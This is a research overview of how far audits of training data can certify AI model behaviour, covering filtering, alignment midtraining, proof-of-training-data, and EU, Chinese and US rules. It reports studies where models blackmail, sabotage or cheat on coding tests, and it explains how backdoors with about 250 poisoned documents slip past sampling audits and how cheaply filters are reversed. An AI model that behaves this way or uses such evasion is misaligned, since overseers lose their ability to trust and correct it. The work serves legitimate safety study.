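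Relevant text can also be scattered through unrelated documents. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from short quotations in English pages. They therefore removed individual medical tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, then predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents was much less effective, equivalent to using about 1/30 of the compute.

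Both methods became more effective as the models grew. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples that slip through.

A claim that a model doesn't know a subject also depends on nobody training it on that subject later. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 305 million tokens of threat-related text over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted relearning more than ten times as long as models that relied on post-training safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid the post-training safeguards.

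Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing this filter, even with 10,000 steps, would cost less than $100 in computing for someone who already had suitable text. Getting the text may be the greater obstacle, since WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to create. For the protein models, the removed sequences were enough to restore the lost performance, at a cost of $47 to $79 for the largest model.

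How much fine-tuning a filter appears to withstand also depends on the test. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed medical documents from the training data of a model with 1 billion weights. After fine-tuning on only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, the model predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. That test measures how well a model predicts the wording of papers, not how well it answers medical questions. A certificate that mentions resistance to fine-tuning would therefore have to specify the test.

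At regular intervals during pretraining, Glarou and Jaggi used some of the removed documents to change the weights in the direction that made the model worse at predicting medical text. This raised the figure to 2.1 million tokens. An auditor who listed every document used in training would find more medical text than under filtering alone, even though the model had less medical knowledge.

Finally, the claim holds only if nobody supplies the missing information when the model is in use. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well. An audit of the training data therefore cannot show that a model will remain ignorant of a subject when it has a search tool or a user pastes in a paper. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen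 subjects, prevented the models from using the abstracts. No combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and the supplied text.

### Adding stories about well-behaved AI

Developers also want to use pretraining data to influence how models behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models behave like the AI systems described in their training data. They compared O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model, after some further training, with three others of the same size. For one, they removed most text about AI. For the other two, they kept the ordinary text and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The AI systems chose well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

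The test had 4,174 short scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned action to choose from. The team based the synthetic documents on 2,671 of these scenarios, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per scenario. They kept the other 1,503, which came from textbooks, out of the training material. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

| Training data | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
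|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones. Adding them also worked on the textbook scenarios, so the model had not simply memorized answers. But all the scenarios had the same two-option format, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote all of them. Tice and colleagues did only one pretraining run per recipe because each took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. A fall of 36 points is unlikely to be a quirk of one run, but the rise from 45% to 51% could be.

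All four models then had the same post-training, which included examples of safe behaviour. With a system prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless answers, the model trained on aligned stories still chose the misaligned action only 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on stories of misaligned AI now also chose misaligned actions less often than the ordinary one, so the harm from those stories did not last. An auditor who ranked the corpora by reading them would probably have put that model's corpus last.

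OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a test of the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's earlier reasoning models. During midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training, the researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens of aligned stories, another on 340 million tokens of misaligned stories, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics, programming and other questions, but gave them no safety training.

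On Tice and colleagues' own scenarios, the copies finished in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. The order broke down in tests less like the stories:

- In seven chat tests, the copies trained on aligned and misaligned stories scored about the same on five. The aligned copy did better on a blackmail scenario, but the misaligned copy did better on a test of concern for human well-being.
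- In tests where the model acted as an agent, for example on programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

In the chat tests, the model behaved at least as well with either set of stories as with none. OpenAI suggests that training on text about failures of either kind may make them more noticeable to the model, so it learns good behaviour faster during reinforcement learning. The study shows that a clear improvement on one test can disappear on others, even those that concern the same kind of misbehaviour. It does not refute Tice and colleagues, because it used less text and added it only in midtraining, and the stage at which such text is added can matter.

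### Similar data, different results

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found a more lasting effect from data that resembled their test less closely. They tested Claude in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a colleague to achieve its goals. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 similar situations in which the assistant always behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%.

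They then had the assistant discuss its values and explain its decisions more fully in the training answers. Its actions in those answers were still always acceptable, but the rate after training fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%. An audit that checked only for bad actions would have given all these datasets the same result.

The most efficient dataset looked much less like the test. In it, users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, and the assistant gave careful answers without taking any action. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well on the test as training on 85 million tokens of the similar situations. The model trained on advice also did best overall in a separate, automated audit of many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on the similar situations had not reduced misbehaviour in that audit.

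Small differences in the quality of the advice also affected behaviour. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped this step, the misbehaviour rate after training was 19% instead of about 1%. The unrevised answers also came from a model instructed to follow the constitution, so an auditor might have approved either version.

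Training material that resembled the test even less also helped. The team trained a model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about admirable AI systems, and its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The stories did not focus on blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. In experiments with the constitution documents, the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Anthropic got these results on its own models and tests, and the researchers say they do not fully understand why some of the methods work.

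Data chosen for its subject can also have the opposite of the intended effect. O'Brien and colleagues added documents with false information about biological threats to their filtered data, hoping to further reduce the models' knowledge of these threats. Training on these documents often raised the models' scores on questions about the threats. The team suspects that the documents familiarized the models with biological concepts, which helped them guess.

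Later training also affects how much a set of documents influences a model's conduct. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained a model with about 110 billion weights on 190 million tokens of documents about AI dispatchers who assign crews to trading voyages. The fictional dispatchers followed a charter that ignored cost. The team then fine-tuned the model on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice.

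When the charter and the lowest price conflicted in new cases, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The team then replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) with ones that favoured the lowest price over the charter, and repeated the fine-tuning. The resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, both versions showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about equally often. Someone who read the 190 million tokens and interviewed the model could therefore have certified the wrong behaviour. Most of these results come from one seed per condition, but Baines and colleagues found similar sensitivity in two smaller models.

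Earlier documents can still influence a model's behaviour. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values because they were previously trained on different descriptions of how they should behave. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports that this kind of influence can be hard to detect before post-training. Models trained on documents about a desired character from the start of pretraining scored 52.1% on a test of that character, against 49.3% for ordinary models, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the gap appeared only after post-training.

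### Claims a data audit can support

The following claims run from the strongest to the weakest, judged by how much support a data audit gives them.

1. **This document is absent from the inspected corpus.** A complete search can establish this for exact copies. Paraphrases and translations are harder to rule out.
2. **The corpus contains little text on this subject.** The auditor needs the filter's error rates, measured on text like that in the corpus.
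3. **The model did not train on this document.** The developer also has to prove that the inspected corpus was the one used, and that it includes the data behind any earlier checkpoint.
4. **The model cannot recall specialist facts that appeared only in the removed text.** This is convincing for arbitrary details and weaker for facts that a model could infer. The auditor should confirm it by testing the model.
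5. **Nobody can use the model to get help with the removed subject.** This also requires that users cannot fine-tune the model, connect it to a search tool or paste in the missing information. A developer who publishes the weights cannot prevent any of these.
6. **This dataset is more likely than another to cause misbehaviour.** Such forecasts can guide testing, but they make too many errors to support a certificate.
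7. **The model will behave well in situations like those in its training data.** Good examples can help, but Claude Sonnet 4 still misbehaved in 15% of test situations after training on thousands of similar ones with good outcomes.
8. **The model will be honest.** Honesty has to hold in situations that the data do not cover, and it can depend on the training method, the order of the stages and a small share of conflicting examples. An auditor can find data that might encourage lying, but finding none is very weak evidence that the model will tell the truth.

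## Proving which data a model was trained on

O'Brien and colleagues knew which data their filtered models were trained on because they did the training themselves. A regulator who receives a corpus and a finished model cannot tell whether the developer left out some of the declared texts or added others. An audit of the corpus therefore establishes nothing about the model until someone shows that the model was trained on that corpus.

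*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) named this problem proof-of-training-data and proposed a first set of practical checks. The goal was a procedure that honest developers nearly always pass and developers who misstate their data nearly always fail.

### What the developer commits to and hands over

Before training, the developer computes a hash of every document, which is a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single bit of the document changes. It then combines the hashes into a random seed:

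s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), c)

Here H is the hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the documents, and c is a number the developer can change to run several experiments on the same data. A public random-number generator turns s into the starting weights and the order of the documents. The last documents in this order stay out of training and later serve as a comparison set.

Deriving the random seed from the training data makes most of the randomness r depend on the data S in the formula f = A(S, r, h). A developer who later swaps one document gets a different seed, and the saved checkpoints no longer match the data order that the seed produces. Without this rule, a developer could make different datasets account for nearly the same model. Theory also shows that a dishonest developer could misuse the randomness in training even when the data and the algorithm are as declared.

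After training, the developer gives the verifier a transcript with the data, code, settings and a series of checkpoints, which most developers save anyway. In their main experiment, Choi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights on 8.8 billion tokens. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, dividing the 18,000-step run into 18 segments.

### Retraining segments and testing for memorization

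The verifier first recomputes the seed and checks the starting weights. It could then repeat the whole run, but a government that did this for every developer would need as much computing power as all of them together. So it retrains only some segments. It loads the checkpoint at the start of a segment, trains on the declared documents in the declared order, and compares the result W′ with the developer's next checkpoint W:

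error = (distance between W′ and W) / (average distance of W′ and W from the segment's starting checkpoint)

The verifier has to accept a small error, because rounding differs between machines and even runs with the same seed diverge. Retraining each segment of the GPT-2 run takes about 5.6% of the original training computation, so Choi and colleagues use a test that needs less computation to choose which segments to retrain.

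The test relies on the fact that a model briefly overfits to whatever it has just read. For a document d and a checkpoint W, they define

memorization = average loss on the comparison set − loss on d

A model's memorization of a document is positive if the model predicts that document better than similar ones it has not seen. In the experiments, memorization jumped in the training segment that contained the document and then slowly faded. The verifier therefore samples documents from a segment and measures how much their memorization rose between the checkpoints before and after it. If the model did not train on those documents in that segment, each has about a 50% chance of showing a larger rise than the median document in the whole dataset. In that case, 15 or more of 20 sampled documents would exceed the median only 2% of the time.

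A related calculation estimates how much of a segment the developer skipped. The verifier finds the level that a tenth of the comparison set falls below. Skipped documents behave like the comparison set, so if the developer skipped half the segment, at least 5% of the segment's documents should fall below that level. Dividing the share that actually falls below it by 10% gives an upper estimate of the skipped fraction. On GPT-2, this estimate distinguished complete segments from segments missing only 5% of their data. A high estimate gives the verifier a reason to retrain the segment, though it does not prove that data is missing.

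These tests need about four loss calculations per sampled document. If a loss calculation takes a third as much computing as a training step on the same text, testing a 1% sample adds 4 × 1% × 1/3, or about 1.3%, to the computing used for the original training. Retraining adds more. The memorization effect also appeared in Pythia models with up to 1 billion weights. It was clearer in the larger models, but in the smallest it weakened towards the end of training.

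The main gap is undeclared data, because the verifier cannot measure memorization of a text it does not know about. Extra training does move the weights further, and Choi and colleagues saw a suspicious jump when they added web text equal to 50% of a segment's data, or code equal to only 5%. Smaller additions can go unnoticed, and a few examples are enough to create a backdoor. The method also does not apply to reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learned to cheat on programming tasks, because the seed has to come from data that exist before the run. Choi and colleagues offered the checks as a first proposal and expected others to find new attacks.

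### Recording every update

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, address the problem of added data by recording each update as it happens. Their software stores a fingerprint of the batch and compressed summaries of the weights before and after the update. It signs each record and links it to the previous one, so a later edit breaks the chain. It also replays a random sample of updates during training to confirm that the declared data and code produce the recorded change. An auditor can then check whether a particular text is in the record.

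At the 1% replay rate that Liu and Sharma used, there is a 99% chance that a single false update would not be replayed, but only a 5% chance that all of 299 false updates would be missed. The software reliably caught additions that the 2023 checks missed in their tests, which spread false data evenly through the run. The practical version depends on a sealed program that runs on the developer's own machine, and the security argument assumes that the developer cannot alter or imitate it.

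### Making two machines agree to the last bit

A verifier who has to tolerate rounding differences must also accept any undeclared change small enough to look like one, so several teams have tried to remove the rounding differences.

In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) calculate each result with extra precision and then round it. Rounding usually removes the tiny differences between chips' results. But if a result lies almost exactly halfway between two permitted values, one chip may round up and another down, so the trainer logs the direction and the auditor copies it. This method produced identical weights on three types of Nvidia chip, and the auditor needed only about 20 to 25 of the logged directions per training step.

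The developer and auditor can then compare hashes instead of distances. If their final hashes differ, they compare the hashes of the checkpoints halfway through the run, then halfway through whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. Even with a million checkpoints, they need only about 20 comparisons to find the first one that differs, and a judge has to rerun only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it.

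Donaghy and colleagues used a software library introduced in *Verde* (2025) to fix the order of every addition when they trained OPEN-1B. Their run had roughly 85,000 steps of 4.7 million tokens each, too many for one person to replay on ordinary hardware, so they propose that many independent auditors each check a few steps.

A cheaper approach exploits the simplicity of low-precision numbers. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, work with a 4-bit format in which every value is a small whole number times a power of two. Adding whole numbers gives the same answer in any order, as long as every partial sum fits into the chip's 24 significant bits. For products of the numbers a₁, a₂, … and b₁, b₂, …, that is certain if

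|a₁b₁| + |a₂b₂| + … < 2²⁴

The software quickly calculates an upper bound on this sum and keeps the chip's fast result if the bound is low enough. Otherwise it uses slower, exact arithmetic. Rhyner and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion weights for 200 steps on AMD and Nvidia chips and got the same bits throughout. With the manufacturers' standard software, the training loss on the two chips differed by up to 13% on the same web text.

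An auditor can also imitate the developer's hardware. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes software that reproduces the matrix multiplications of Nvidia chips bit for bit on ordinary processors. The developer only has to disclose which chip it used and can leave its code unchanged. Large companies have also begun to control rounding for their own purposes. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that the training software for DeepSeek-V4, a frontier model, is deterministic from end to end. A run can therefore be repeated on the same equipment, but, as Donaghy and colleagues point out, another type of chip may not produce the same bits.

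### Cryptographic proofs of training

All of these methods require someone to see the data or to trust a program on the developer's machine. A zero-knowledge proof avoids both requirements. The developer publishes cryptographic commitments to its data and weights, then proves that each training step followed from them, without revealing either.

The difficulty is that producing the proof takes a lot of computation and memory. The developer has to redo the calculation in a special kind of whole-number arithmetic and account for every intermediate value. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one LoRA step for a model with 7 billion weights uses about 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total, and fits on one chip only because the software handles one layer at a time.

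The largest model in Liang and colleagues' list of earlier proofs of complete training steps is an image network with 10.1 million weights, in a system called Kaizen. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reached far larger language models by proving only the small updates of LoRA fine-tuning. The table compares the scale of the approaches and the resources they require.

| Method | Largest model | Cost |
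|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, memorization tests | 1 billion weights | 1.3% of training, plus retraining |
| Srivastava and colleagues, logged rounding | 117 million | 1.2 to 1.4 times normal training time, 1.3 to 1.7 for the auditor |
| Donaghy and colleagues, fixed order of operations | 1.61 billion | 5.2 to 6.8 times normal training time |
| Liu and Sharma, signed records and replay | 2.02 billion | Up to 1.19 times the time and 1.11 times the memory |
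| Rhyner and colleagues, exact low-precision sums | 14 billion (8 billion in the test across manufacturers) | 12 to 61% more time on larger inputs |
| Kaizen, cryptographic proof | 10.1 million | 882 seconds per step |
| Liao and colleagues, cryptographic proof of LoRA | 13 billion | About 1,000 times the step itself |

Only Donaghy and colleagues applied their method to the full pretraining of a language model with more than a billion weights. Xia and colleagues report that cryptographic proofs for LoRA take 122 to 249 seconds per step for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. At that rate, a short fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps would take a few minutes to carry out and between 34 and 69 hours to prove. Proving times may fall quickly, since Xia and colleagues also list a newer system that needs only 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four chips, plus under a fifth of a second for the check.

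A proof of LoRA fine-tuning starts from a fixed base model and does not establish how that model was trained. The proof is valid even if the base model learned from undeclared data.

### Why nobody can settle the question afterwards

An outsider who has only the finished model may try membership inference, which checks whether the model behaves as if it had seen a text, usually by looking for an abnormally low loss on it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites research showing that such tests cannot reliably confirm or rule out that a developer used a particular record, and concludes that developers should commit to their data before training.

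Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, explain the problem in terms of the false positive rate:

false positive rate = the chance that the test reports "trained on x" for a model that did not train on x

Estimating it would require training the same model repeatedly without x. Outsiders do not know a commercial model's exact training procedure or the rest of its training data, and could rarely afford the runs.

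Testing the released model on other texts does not reliably measure the false alarm rate for a particular article, meaning how often models that never saw it would still predict it very well. Suppose that half of all such models predict the article very well, while every model predicts all other unseen articles badly. A check on those other articles would suggest that false alarms never happen, although the true rate for this article is 50%. This is a practical concern because the experiments with repeated training found that models trained on the same data often differ on individual inputs.

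Comparison texts are also hard to choose. A model cannot have trained on articles published after its training cutoff, but those articles also differ from older ones because they mention new events. Unpublished drafts of the same article cover the same events, but once the final version is public, other websites may quote or discuss it, and a model can learn its contents from them without training on the article itself.

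The memorization tests in proof-of-training-data are more reliable because the verifier has checkpoints from before and after each segment and uses a random part of the same dataset for comparison. The verifier also tests a whole segment rather than one disputed text.

Zhang and colleagues describe three ways to get sound evidence about a single text. In the first, the owner hides a random marker in the text before publishing it. For example, a newspaper could add a random nine-digit number to an article. The auditor later ranks all N possible numbers by how well the model predicts them, and reports a match only if the real one is among the top k. If the model never saw the number, then

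false positive rate ≤ k / N

Three methods can show that a developer trained a model on a text. In the first, the owner inserts a randomly chosen number into the text before publishing it, then checks whether the model ranks that number among the k most likely. With a billion possible numbers and k = 1,000, any model not trained on the text has a one-in-a-million chance of ranking it that high. In the second, the owner adds a statistical watermark to the data. The third is to make the model reproduce a long passage that it could hardly have produced by chance. A negative result does not show that the text was absent, because a model can be trained on a text without reproducing it.

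### What a perfect proof would deliver

If cryptographic proofs took little enough computation to use on any training run, a regulator could establish S, the data from every stage, as long as the proof went back to the random starting weights. That would supply the step missing from the argument that a model did not train on a given document. If the run were also reproducible, like that of OPEN-1B, anyone could confirm that the declared training produces the released model.

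Proof of what a model was trained on would not show how it behaves. For example, it could certify that Feng and colleagues' Qwen and Llama student models were trained on the same number sequences, but someone would still have to question both to learn that only one had acquired a strong preference for cats. Even a full description of the model, including its weights, may not reveal every behaviour. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) shows theoretically that a trainer can hide one that nobody else can feasibly find.

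Developers can instead prove a model's test result. However, Liang and colleagues caution that a certificate like theirs is evidence about one stated property, not a general guarantee of a model's safety or origin.

Even a certified property may not hold beyond the audit set. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examines cryptographic schemes that certify a model's accuracy or fairness on a fixed audit set, and shows that a dishonest developer could engineer the training data to pass. One model was certified as over 99% accurate on the audit set but scored less than 30% on fresh samples from the same source. The proof was mathematically sound, and the model had achieved the certified score.

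Luck and colleagues propose stricter security definitions, which require the result to hold for new samples, and a general protocol that meets these definitions. The earlier calculation with 299 test inputs also holds only if the developer has not prepared the model for those inputs.

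## Data requirements in EU and Chinese AI rules

Regulators in the European Union and China rely on documents, records and samples to check training data, and do not ask developers for cryptographic proof. Both also set requirements for the finished model, which developers have to meet separately from the data requirements.

### Data for high-risk systems in the EU

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. According to AGORA's *EU AI Act*, an entry in a database of AI laws, the Act's duties on accuracy, evaluation, cybersecurity and transparency depend on the level of risk. Many of the strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as choosing between job applicants, and Annex I covers products that EU safety law already regulates.

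The high-risk rules do not apply yet. Cooley, a law firm, reports that an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force on 27 July 2026. The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027.

The main data duties are in Article 10, and the European Commission's *Article 10* gives the amended text. Datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also take account of where customers will use the system, under what conditions and with which people. Developers must manage how they collect, label and clean the data, look for biases that could harm people or lead to illegal discrimination, and identify gaps.

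Suppose a developer trains an eye-disease model on photographs from four types of camera and plans to sell it to clinics that use a fifth. An auditor applying Article 10 could spot the gap from a list of the cameras used in training. But a clinic could not have used that list to tell which of the ten models in Google's underspecification study worked best on the fifth camera.

Checking a dataset for bias can require sensitive information, such as people's ethnicity, that EU privacy law protects strictly. A paragraph of the original Article 10 let developers of high-risk systems use such information in exceptional cases. The 2026 amendments deleted that paragraph, and Article 10 now refers to a separate Article 4a. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments extended the legal basis for some uses of this information.

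Article 10 also covers the data used to test a system. This matters for a certificate because an accuracy score is poor evidence if the patients tested differ from those the system will be used on. But the article does not specify how the system must respond to any input.

### Testing, accuracy and robustness

Articles 9 and 15 contain the requirements for the system itself. Under Article 9, developers must test a high-risk system before they put it on the market, using metrics and probability thresholds defined in advance and suited to the system's purpose.

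The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its life. Developers must declare the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. Where appropriate, they must also defend against data poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates the training data, and against tampering with pretrained components.

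Neither article gives a number. Article 15 instead requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the provisions on both subjects. Much will depend on which tests regulators accept. If they accept average accuracy on ordinary images, for example, all fifty of Google's ResNet-50 classifiers would get nearly the same result, despite their very different scores on pixelated images.

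The Act contains one shortcut based on data. Under Article 42, regulators presume that a system meets the matching requirement in Article 10 if the developer has trained and tested it on data that reflect the setting in which customers will use it. The presumption covers only that requirement, not accuracy or robustness, so a suitable dataset cannot replace the tests in Articles 9 and 15. Good test results do not excuse a poor dataset either. If an outside assessor refuses a certificate because the training data fall short, the developer has to retrain the system before applying again.

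A certified system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the developer did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The definition does not mention retraining on the same data. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, such retraining changed which jailbreaks worked on a model, so a developer who watches only for changes in the data could miss an important change in the model's behavior.

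### The public summary for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chat assistants. Article 53 requires their developers to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training, following a template from the EU's AI Office. This duty has applied to new models since August 2025, including those released under open licences. Developers also need a policy for complying with EU copyright law.

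The summary is meant to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. According to the Act's introductory text, it should therefore be broad rather than technically detailed, for example by listing the main data collections and describing the other sources. A newspaper could use such a list to decide whether to ask a developer about its articles.

The list would help little in predicting a model's behaviour. For example, Lu and colleagues trained two copies of a model on the same corpora in opposite orders. Their lists would have been identical, but one copy kept refusing harmful requests much better than the other.

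Article 55 of the Act requires developers to evaluate their most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", and to include adversarial testing. Publishing a longer summary of the training data does not satisfy this requirement.

### Numerical pass marks in China

The Chinese standard on generative AI, GB/T 45654-2025, sets numerical limits for both data and models. It took effect on 1 November 2025, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated it into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The standard grew out of TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024 that already covered training corpora, models and other safety measures (English copy in AGORA, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*).

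The "T" in the standard's number means it is recommended, not mandatory. It still matters in practice because it supports the filing and registration of AI services that could shape public opinion. CSET considers it unclear whether the authorities can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

Developers must sample each data source, such as a website or an open dataset, before they collect from it, and they may not use the source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy". After collection, they must sample the data again and filter all of it before training. The banned content falls into 29 categories, which include incitement to overthrow the socialist system, gender discrimination, and violations of copyright or privacy.

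An appendix describes how an assessor can check compliance. The table lists the appendix's main numerical tests. A "type" of data means text, images, audio or video.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Model's answers, checked by people | 1,000 test questions | 90% acceptable |
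| Model's answers, checked by software | 1,000 test questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The appendix is "for reference", so the sample of 4,000 items and its 96% pass mark are a suggested method. The 5% limit for each source and the 90% pass mark for answers also appear in the main text as requirements.

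A service must pass each test separately, so it fails if 99.9% of the training data is acceptable but only 88% of the model's answers are. The tests of answers use the same 29 categories as the data rules, plus two more for seriously inaccurate and unhelpful answers in fields such as medicine.

Developers must also inspect their models regularly for backdoors and repeat their safety assessment after important updates. The assessor checks that the developer has a method for detecting backdoors and has kept records of using it. The appendix sets no minimum detection rate for the method.

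### What a sample of 4,000 documents can detect

Suppose that 250 harmful documents lie among 10 million. The chance that a randomly chosen document is one of them is 250/10,000,000, or 0.000025. The chance that a sample of 4,000 contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.000025)⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

More than 90% of samples would therefore contain none of the harmful documents. The corpus could still pass if a sample did contain one, because a 96% pass mark allows 160 unacceptable items in a sample of 4,000.

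*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor during pretraining in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and that this number barely changed with the size of the model or dataset. The larger the dataset, however, the less likely a random sample of a given size is to include any of those documents. If 250 such documents were among the 332.2 million in the OPEN-1B dataset, a random sample of 4,000 would include at least one only 0.3% of the time.

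The manual check is much better at measuring how clean a corpus is overall:

| Unacceptable share of the corpus | Expected number in a sample of 4,000 | Chance that the corpus passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0025% (250 in 10 million) | 0.1 | Almost 100% |
| 3% | 120 | Over 99.9% |
| 4% | 160 | About 52% |
| 5% | 200 | About 0.2% |

The check reliably distinguishes a corpus with 3% unacceptable content from one with 5%. This makes it a reasonable test for a regulator who wants to keep developers from training on large amounts of banned material. But a corpus of 10 million documents that passes could still contain 300,000 unacceptable ones.

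The software check covers far more text. A 10% sample of 10 million documents is a million documents, which would include about 25 of the 250 harmful ones. Even if the software flagged all 25, the corpus would pass, because a 98% pass mark allows 20,000 unacceptable documents in a million. The software could also miss all 25, because it looks for banned keywords and categories, and a document that plants a backdoor need not match any of them.

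The rule for individual sources can work better if the harmful documents come from one place. Suppose an attacker puts all 250 on a website with 1,000 pages. A random sample of 20 pages would have a 99.7% chance of including at least one of them, and the site, with 25% of its pages harmful, would be far over the 5% limit. This works only if the reader recognises the pages as illegal or unhealthy. An attacker could also spread the documents over many large sites, where they would make up a tiny share of each.

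An auditor who wanted a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 250 would have to sample about 119,000 of the 10 million documents. At a minute each, that would take about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work. The pass mark would also have to change so that finding a single document of this kind stopped the training run until someone had investigated. The standard already has a similar rule for human-labelled examples that teach a model to perform tasks. If a spot check finds any illegal or unhealthy content in a batch, the developer has to discard the whole batch.

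The tests of the model have a similar weakness. If a model gives an unacceptable answer to one question in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 questions has a 9.5% chance of revealing it. A 90% pass mark also allows up to 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000. Ordinary test questions are unlikely to trigger a backdoor, however many the assessor asks.

The standard suggests that developers build a bank of risky questions, use it to improve the model, and then test the model again. This is sensible engineering, but a later assessment needs different questions. In their work on cryptographic certificates, Luck and colleagues showed how far a model's score on a known test can differ from its performance on fresh examples.

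### Proposals in the US Congress

The main proposals for federal AI rules in the United States focus on the trained model. As of early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three major bills on frontier AI (the most capable models), and none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

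The bills differ mainly in who tests the models and what happens next:

- **The SAFE AI Act** would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act** would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Independent organisations would carry out the checks.
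- **The FRONTIER Act** would also rely on independent organisations, but it sets no binding federal safety standards.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. It would also require safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). These provisions could lead companies to disclose information about their data, but the bill centres on testing the model.

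The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act as it stood in July, before its sponsor revised it. That version defined frontier models by training compute, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to publish a report on the capabilities and risks of each new or substantially modified model. The largest developers would also have to give an independent verifier access to unredacted materials and records at any time. These could include records about training data, although the summary does not specifically mention them.

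A data audit can't rule out that another training run on the same data would produce a different model. An evaluator avoids this problem by testing the model that a company is about to release. The evaluator still has to find the rare failures, and information about the data can help, as it would have in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments with insecure code.

A 2025 US bill would have required developers to hand over training data, code and weights on request, as part of a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Biometric Update, a trade news site, reports that the programme would have included adversarial tests by the department and, where feasible, independent assessments. Developers that refused to take part would have faced fines of at least $1 million a day.

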